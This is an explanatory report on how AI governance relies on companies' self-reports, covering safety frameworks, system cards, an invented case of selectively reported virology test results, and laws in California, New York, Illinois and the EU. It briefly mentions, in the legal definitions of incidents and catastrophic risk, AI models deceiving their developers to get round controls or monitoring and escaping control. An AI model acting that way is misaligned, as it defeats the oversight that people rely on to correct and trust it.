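# Organisational self-reporting and public trust in AI governance

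## What is self-reporting, and why does AI governance rely on it?

Self-reporting is an organisation's own account, to a regulator or to the public, of its conduct, test results, compliance or failures. Much of modern regulation relies on it. Taxpayers, for example, declare their income, and factories declare their emissions. AI governance, the laws, standards and company rules that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence, relies on it especially heavily. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among them), write their own safety policies, run or commission the tests on their own models, and largely decide what to disclose.

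Kahn (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people outside AI companies have to trust what the companies say about their safety tests. Miles Brundage, the former policy chief, contrasted this with buying a vacuum cleaner. Independent laboratories have already tested the battery against set standards, so the buyer doesn't have to take the maker's word that it won't catch fire.

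### Four kinds of report

AI companies report on their policies, results, compliance and accidents, and each type of report can go wrong in a different way.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It consists mostly of promises, so when it is published, readers can check little beyond whether those promises are specific enough that someone could later tell if the company broke them.

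A system card is a document that a developer releases with a model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. Companies also use the older term "model card" for much the same thing. A system card's claims are about work already done, so they are either true or false when the card is published.

In a compliance report, a company states that it has done what a law or its own framework requires. California, for example, requires frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The company judges its own compliance, and when the standard is its own framework, it has also written the standard.

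An incident report is a notice to an authority or the public that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Companies probably fail to report incidents more often than they file outright false reports. Unreported incidents are hard to detect because, from outside, a company that hides its accidents looks the same as one that has none.

### Who does the checking

Standards bodies call a company's assessment of its own product first-party assessment. Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) covers checks by someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic model before buying it would count. *Third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), also in Electropedia, requires the assessor to be independent of both the maker and the users.

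Writers on AI do not use "third-party" consistently. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by the state's governor, use "second-party" for contractors whom a developer hires to test its model and reserve "third-party" for people with no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, notes that some people would call a paid consultant's work a third-party audit, though the payment may disqualify it as external oversight. A reader therefore learns little from the phrase "third-party testing" in a system card. It matters more who paid the testers, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish what they found. Li and her co-authors want the public to know all of this.

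In the strict sense, a third-party audit is a check of a company's claims by an outside body that can see non-public information. Academics and journalists who test a chatbot through its public website have found real faults, but they are not auditors in this sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem that audits are meant to solve, which is that a company has access to the relevant information but lacks credibility, while outsiders who may be credible usually can't see that information.

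### What only the developer can see

Economists use the term information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows much more than the other. A frontier developer knows what data went into a model and what went wrong during training. It also knows which tests its staff ran but never published, which models it has finished but not released, and how its employees use them. Outsiders learn most of this only if the company or an insider tells them.

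The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released model produces evidence even if its maker doesn't cooperate, because customers complain, researchers test it and rivals analyse it, while a model used only inside the company produces no such evidence. Internal models may also be riskier, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them change experimental code or launch training runs. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, keep inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper see a circular problem, in which a regulator needs information to oversee internal models but could compel that information only through oversight.

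*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that developers ought to disclose, most of which outsiders don't know. They include whether internal models run for seconds or days without human steering, and what share of the changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Some facts of this sort have come out. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development, and that a preview version made them on average four times as productive. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for both claims.

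Even measures of openness can depend on self-reports. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on reports that the developers themselves submitted. Li and colleagues cite average transparency scores of 47% for risks, 31% for what developers do to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use.

Li and her co-authors argue that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology as new and complex as AI, especially its harms. A company's report can therefore be wrong even if the company discloses everything it knows in good faith.

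AI governance relies on self-reporting partly because companies hold the facts about their systems and employ many of the people who can interpret them. Some details should stay inside the company, since a full description of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it. Inspection also requires legal powers and scarce technical staff. Politics has favoured self-reporting too. After California's governor vetoed a more ambitious bill in 2024, the legislature turned to SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as "very light-touch" and as using transparency to secure safety. The case for making reports compulsory, as given on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, was that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all reporting was consistent or sufficient.

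### One test result, from the laboratory to the newspaper

An invented example shows how much discretion the asymmetry gives developers. A developer called Larch has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. Larch has promised in its safety framework to apply stronger safeguards if the model matches trained virologists on a troubleshooting test, on which the virologists average 50%.

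Larch must first decide which tests to run. Its staff could give the model 120 written questions, which takes a day, or watch volunteers use it in a real laboratory, which takes months. The release is six weeks away, so they choose the questions, along with a small trial in which the model can use specialist software. They also choose to test the version that customers will get, which has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

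The model answers 54 questions correctly, gets 36 wrong and refuses 30, so Larch has to decide how to count the refusals. If they count as failures, the model scores 54 out of 120, or 45%, which is below the virologists' score. If they are excluded, it scores 54 out of 90, or 60%, which is above it. Both methods are defensible. The lower figure describes what an ordinary customer can get out of the model. The higher one is a better guess at what someone could get after finding a way round the refusals, assuming the refused questions were no harder than the rest. Larch uses the lower figure, so it does not have to add the stronger safeguards it promised.

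The team then writes the system card, which gives the score as 45%, "below the expert average", and does not mention refusals. The model completed 7 of 12 tasks in the software trial, but the team regards so small a sample as preliminary and leaves the result out.

Finally, Larch decides what to publish, where and when. It puts the system card online on release day, and a blog post summarises the biology chapter in one sentence, which states that the model remains below expert level. A reporter with an hour to deadline writes that Larch's new model has passed its biosecurity tests, and a newspaper reader remembers only that it passed.

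Nobody in this story lied, and every published number is accurate. Yet the reader now believes something that Larch's own data put in doubt, and has no way to find out. The reporter would have had to know to ask about refusals, and only Larch could have answered. Brundage and colleagues complain that real public reports rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

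Researchers have tried to specify what a report must contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria, and under its rules a report must meet all of them to give outsiders enough to scrutinise. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to published reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they did not automatically excuse omissions made on security grounds, but accepted them if a third party had vouched for the missing material. A standard like this would do much to address Larch's silence on refusals. But because it grades only disclosure, a company that invented its numbers could score well.

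### Trust and trustworthiness

The newspaper reader trusts Larch, but that does not show whether Larch deserves that trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that public debate confuses whom people trust with who is trustworthy, and she separates the two questions in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Pollsters can answer the first fairly easily. The second is much harder because untrustworthy people have to hide their dishonesty, since a dishonest promise fails if everyone can see through it. Popularity is no substitute for evidence either. O'Neill replies that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit "jolly well can" be wrong, despite the advertiser's claim that they cannot.

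The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or body one might trust. An AI company is trustworthy if it is in fact honest, competent and reliable, whether or not others believe it is. It needs all three qualities, because an honest laboratory that runs its tests badly will publish false results.

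Warranted trust is trust that people give because there is good evidence of trustworthiness. The encyclopedia calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. A careful investor who reads every document and still falls for a fraud has justified trust that is not well-grounded. Someone who believes all companies will be right about the honest ones, but only by luck. Such trust is not warranted in the sense that matters for governance, because it does not help them judge the next company.

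*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to a particular contract, and that any discussion of that trust should state the contract. It helps to be equally specific about trust in companies. Someone might reasonably trust Larch to copy a score correctly into a table but not to report an embarrassing accident. The paper also distinguishes distrust, which involves a belief that the other party may act against one's interests, from a lack of trust, such as that of a person who has never heard of Larch.

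O'Neill's distinction raises two questions about self-reporting, whether the reports are true and whether people believe them. Answering one does not answer the other, as two of O'Neill's examples show. Doctors correctly told parents that the MMR vaccine was safer than measles, but some parents in Britain and Germany did not believe them and refused it. Bernard Madoff falsely told his clients that he was investing their money, and even financial professionals believed him and gave him billions.

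The questions may even call for different evidence. O'Neill observes that information can be good enough to hold an institution to account and still be useless to the public. Her example is a medical consent form that satisfies lawyers but baffles patients. Similarly, a system card that met all 28 of STREAM's criteria might help a biosecurity specialist but not a newspaper reader. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill calls the aim of having more trust misconceived and says the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy but not the untrustworthy.

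### Why public belief matters at all

Even if companies' reports are true and a competent regulator knows it, the public's opinion of those reports may be more than a public relations problem.

Governments need people to go along with rules, even burdensome ones. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, recalls that wartime governments survived food shortages where people trusted the rationing system. A state that lets a company release a powerful model on the strength of a safety report is asking its citizens to accept a risk that they cannot measure. Public support can come after a rule is introduced. The United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968, and most Americans eventually accepted laws that made people wear them, though 65% still opposed such laws in a 1984 poll cited by Li and colleagues. But people could count road deaths, whereas nobody can count the catastrophes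 that a safety framework has prevented, so the public has much less evidence beyond the word of the people involved.

Belief also affects whether people use the products. Brundage and colleagues argue that weak outside scrutiny already limits confident use of AI where the stakes are high, and that broad adoption will require trust backed by credible checks. But use is a poor measure of trust. O'Neill notes that people who really mistrust tap water can buy bottled water, but when they cannot opt out, their behaviour shows neither trust nor mistrust. The same is partly true of AI, because someone who refuses to use chatbots still lives with AI's effects on wider society.

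The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* points out that people have to act on far more information than they could ever gather or verify. Few voters have the expertise to say whether a virologist's average score is the right threshold for Larch to use, or whether refusals should count as failures. They can choose whether to leave such decisions to specialists, as patients do with surgeons. They still face that choice if auditors examine the company and an official body examines the auditors. As O'Neill says of guardians, no chain of guarantees is ever complete, so the public has to take somebody's word at some point.

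## Which AI laws and commitments depend on companies' own reports?

By December 2026, the largest AI companies had made three sets of voluntary promises to governments and could also file a voluntary report under a G7 scheme. Binding reporting rules applied to them in California and the European Union, with New York and Illinois to follow in January 2027. All these arrangements start from documents that the companies write themselves, but they differ greatly in whether anyone else may check the evidence behind those documents.

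### Promises before laws

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and two other companies made commitments at the White House that included red-teaming, which means having insiders and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous faults. They also promised to publish a report on every important new model, covering its capabilities, limits and suitable uses. Eight more companies joined that September. No agency was responsible for checking the reports, and a company that broke its commitments risked only its reputation. Researchers who later scored the companies' compliance had to rely mostly on what the companies had chosen to publish.

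At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would judge whether a model had reached that level. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that limit. This was a much stronger promise than the one in 2023, but every company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

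The G7's Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework is open to a wider range of organisations. Since February 2025, they have been able to answer 39 open questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) studied the first cycle in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, using the reports, 110 survey responses and interviews. Twenty-four organisations had reported by late November 2025, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Their reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten combined those with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Customers would often have been unable to tell from the reports which of two companies tested more carefully.

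Bogen and colleagues still think the exercise was worth doing. Answering the questions can push a small company to improve its risk management and can get departments in a large one to talk to each other. These benefits don't depend on outsiders believing the answers. But Bogen and colleagues doubt that public reporting alone is enough to make companies manage risk well, and they want stronger verification of what companies submit. Some participants might resist that. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of them and heard objections to scoring or ranking the reports.

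### California turns the promise into a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, made the voluntary safety framework compulsory. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

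Computing power is only a proxy for danger, and Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that lawmakers can easily set the threshold in the wrong place, burdening fairly harmless models or missing ones that matter. Outsiders also can't readily count a company's computing operations, so whether the law applies depends partly on the company's own figures. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

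A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, the security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no danger thresholds, but it requires the company to comply with whatever it has published, and a breach can lead to a penalty. The main advance on the Seoul commitments is that the state can now enforce a promise that the company wrote. The company can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because vague commitments are hard to break, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to promise little.

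When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, no later than the release. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. There may be no outside evaluators, because the law does not require anyone to hire them. The company sends its summaries on internal use to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies.

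Accidents fall under the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

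A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Only the item on deception clearly reaches near misses. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have nothing to report under the item on weights. The drafters narrowed the list on purpose. According to a California State Assembly analysis of late amendments, they cut certain categories back to incidents that actually result in harm. (The chapter of the same Act that protects employees who speak up has a slightly wider definition, which also counts theft of weights that leads to property damage.)

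A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The penalty for a false or missing report is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The reporting duty and the ban on false statements also apply to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

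An earlier, tougher version of the bill had a section on independent third-party audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which graded the bill that August. The amendments that the Assembly's analysts described removed this section, added the good-faith exception and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the law was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law as what California's political process would accept.

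### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's law word for word, including the thresholds and the four kinds of incident. The differences mostly make it stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The company must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred, so delaying a formal finding doesn't extend the deadline. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office, which can write further rules. A company also needs the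 office's agreement to use an alternative schedule for reports on internal use, whereas in California the company chooses the schedule itself.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Act has the same thresholds, 72-hour deadline and penalties as New York's law, and the state's emergency management agency is in charge. The Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as delaying the duty to publish a framework until January 2028, but another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), mentions a delay only for the audits.

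Those audits are the new part. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it complies with the part of the law that covers frameworks. The auditor gets access to the materials it needs and must also assess the company's internal controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model, though the Act has rules on conflicts of interest. The company may then redact the report for reasons such as trade secrets or security before sending it to the state and publishing it. The company must keep an unredacted copy but, as DLA Piper points out, the Act gives no state body an explicit right to see it.

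All three are state laws, but frontier models reach customers everywhere, and anyone in the world can read a framework that California required a company to publish. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a consensus on frontier regulation is emerging around published safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The European Union

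For most products it regulates closely, the EU lets manufacturers declare that their own products meet the rules. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the EU's AI Act broadly follows this pattern but treats general-purpose AI separately. A company whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, must normally assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

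The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties themselves are mandatory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that follows the safety and security chapter gives the AI Office its safety framework. By the time each new model reaches the market, it also submits a report with its test results and its reasons for judging the risks acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators.

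The Code's deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The breach category includes the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt. A company would therefore have to report the theft in the example above to the EU within five days, but might not have to report it in California.

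Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is about $1 million, which is roughly 26 minutes of that developer's revenue.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

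On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signing followed a series of AI hacking incidents, including one at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The accord has four voluntary steps. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, the companies will set up "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work. Each company will also create a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its makers intend),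 and that the staff who oversee models should have enough power to do so.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the parties announced no means of enforcing it. He mentioned a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and an official to oversee it. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. As reported, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so the accord provides for less public disclosure than Illinois, where the public gets at least a redacted copy. But its audits check whether controls work, which is a more demanding test than whether a company has followed its own framework.

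| Regime | What companies report, and to whom | Deadline | Who may check | Cost of a false or missing report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Capabilities, limits and suitable uses of new models, to the public | Each major release | Nobody by right | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Safety framework, to the public | February 2025 | Nobody by right | Reputation |
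| G7 Hiroshima framework (2025) | Answers to 39 questions, to the OECD, which publishes them | None after the first cycle; yearly updates encouraged | Nobody by right | Reputation |
| California, SB 53 (2026) | Framework and transparency reports, to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No inspection power in the Act; Attorney General may sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
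| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | Much as in California, with confidential reports to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at imminent risk | Office may write further rules; Attorney General may sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (2027) | Much as in New York, plus a redacted audit report, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General | Incidents as in New York; audits yearly from 2028 | Auditor whom the company hires; Attorney General may sue | As in New York |
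| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework, model reports and serious incidents, to the AI Office | Model report by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days | AI Office may demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Joint Commitment (2026) | Internal and external auditors' findings, to a committee of the company's board | None reported | Auditor with whom the company partners | "Morally binding" only |

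### The case for relying on companies

A legislature would find it hard to write its own test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because many of the people who could design one work for the AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that there is not yet a settled science of testing such models. Models eventually score so well on a test that it no longer distinguishes between them, and a certificate goes out of date as soon as the system changes. A law that required one particular test today would probably require the wrong one. If each company chooses a method and has to publish it, others can at least compare the methods and learn which work.

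Rules also become outdated. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute compares the three state laws and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The proposals of a House task force on AI offer some evidence of this. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026, less than two years after the task force published them, that technological change had helped make them obsolete.

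*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench bad policy if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It proposes letting companies design their own safety practices but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify the claims. This approach goes back to the report by Li and colleagues for California's governor. Even if the first reports are poor, lawmakers will know more when they write the next law.

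Several contributors to the Carnegie study have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote the California report, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the study, is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen works at the California office that receives the incident reports. These jobs are relevant to how much readers should trust the study's argument, though they don't make it wrong.

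Defenders of the Joint Commitment doubt that officials need to be much involved. Trump argued that it is very hard to send somebody in to examine models so complex. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies are at stake if something goes wrong and so will be "policing each other". This is a serious argument, because one company's disaster could bring harsh regulation down on all of them. Each therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, and rivals are among the few people with the skill to notice if they are not. Six competitors also agreed to outside audits without waiting for Congress, which has been at an impasse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from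 the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Mutual policing is limited in practice, however, because companies see no more than the public does of the models their rivals keep for internal use. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to relying so heavily on self-policing when companies' intentions may not match the public interest. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, since the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions.

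Companies' expertise and the speed at which tests go out of date are good reasons for lawmakers not to prescribe tests, but much weaker reasons to deny officials the power to see companies' raw results. That power does not go out of date when the tests change. The argument that reporting will provide evidence for later laws also depends on it, because those laws will be no better than the reports they draw on. California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. It will be anonymised and aggregated, and it may contain very little because the definition of an incident leaves out most near misses.

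### How much can officials verify?

Suppose a hypothetical company, Larch, is a large frontier developer under California's law. It must publish a summary of its virology test and the result. Larch does so, reporting that its model scored 45%, but it does not disclose that refusals lowered the score. The Attorney General could argue that the summary was materially misleading. Larch would reply that it counted refusals as failures in good faith and that this method is reasonable.

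That argument would probably never take place, because state officials wouldn't know about the refusals. The Act doesn't empower them to enter Larch's offices, demand its test data or run the model. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but it reviews what the company sends. The Attorney General could obtain documents in a lawsuit or use some general investigative powers under other laws, but would first need a reason to suspect something. Larch must keep anything it redacts from a published document for five years, but that rule doesn't cover the refusals because Larch never put them in the document.

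New York's officials would be in much the same position unless the new office uses its rule-making power to ask for more. An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have let the state's Attorney General see unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final Act's transparency and reporting sections do not include this right.

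From 2028, an auditor in Illinois might well come across the 30 refusals. But the auditor's main task is to judge whether Larch complied with the section on frameworks. If Larch's framework did not specify how to count refusals, the auditor could find full compliance and at most recommend a clearer rule. State officials would read that recommendation in the copy that Larch had redacted.

The AI Office in Brussels could do considerably more to check a company's report. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a company and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to the source code if necessary. An official who wondered about Larch's 45% could ask for all 120 answers. These powers are only a few months old, and they may not deter anyone if the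 office lacks the staff to use them. Still, the AI Act is the only regime in the table that gives officials an explicit right to check what a report describes as well as the report itself.

Singer and colleagues write that SB 53's approach empowers government bodies to verify what the industry claims. Judging by the text of the Act, this overstates the state's powers. California can punish a lie it learns about, which gives companies some reason to be honest, and employees may tell it things that a company would not. But verification ordinarily means checking a claim without relying on whoever made it, and California has few tools for that. The Carnegie study itself concedes that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Li and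 colleagues had called transparency alone insufficient and asked for independent verification. The group fears that without such verification the state will enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

Federal officials may in practice see more than any state does. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, also describes a government veto over releases as the status quo. This seems to conflict with Trump's promise, on the day he signed the accord, that the government would not limit AI's development. According to CFR, outsiders can examine a model only if the company agrees, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Even if some officials examine models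 closely under such terms, the public cannot see their findings and has to take the government's word as well as the company's.

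## How well have AI companies' reports held up when outsiders checked them?

Few officials have the power to verify what AI companies report, so academics, campaigners and journalists have done most of the checking, mainly using documents the companies chose to publish. They have strong evidence that companies leave out important facts, and they have documented safety promises that were too vague to enforce or that companies later rewrote. They have shown much less outright falsehood, but published documents alone would seldom be enough to show it.

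### What companies leave out

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined a year later. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the signed text. A company got a point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

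The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of the 30 points), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its maker's safeguards. This is less of a concern for the signatories that hardly develop models, and for Meta, one of the 11, which was giving away the weights of its main models anyway.

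A company could score zero in this study for work it had done but not made public, so excellent security that was kept private scored the same as no security. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that for each security indicator, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

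The scoring can also be too generous. Larch, the invented developer that left 30 refusals out of its system card, would have earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. All 16 real companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition, in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

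The drop in the average score exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used stricter criteria for several indicators and added four companies, none of which scored above 32. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

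The worst gap for safety is in what companies disclose about their test methods. Companies usually publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that they reveal little about how they ran the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

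The two studies share a method and two authors, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. (Klyman joined Google after the team had finished its 2025 scores.) Still, omission is the failing with the strongest evidence, because anyone can check the scores against the companies' documents.

### Grades for conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is an attempt to grade how responsibly AI companies behave. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Their evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

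The index found that companies' stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", but this is a judgement based on only three companies. The reviewers contrast reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Nobody calculated whether companies that promise more also do more.

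The institute has also long advocated aggressive action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how a company got its grade. Mistral objected that the approach penalises open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The grades are best read as the opinions of well-informed critics. The documents behind them are more useful, because even a reader who distrusts the institute can use them to check whether a company changed its policy.

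### A requirement that OpenAI called ambiguous

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards the framework required. California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so the accusation could become the first test of the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

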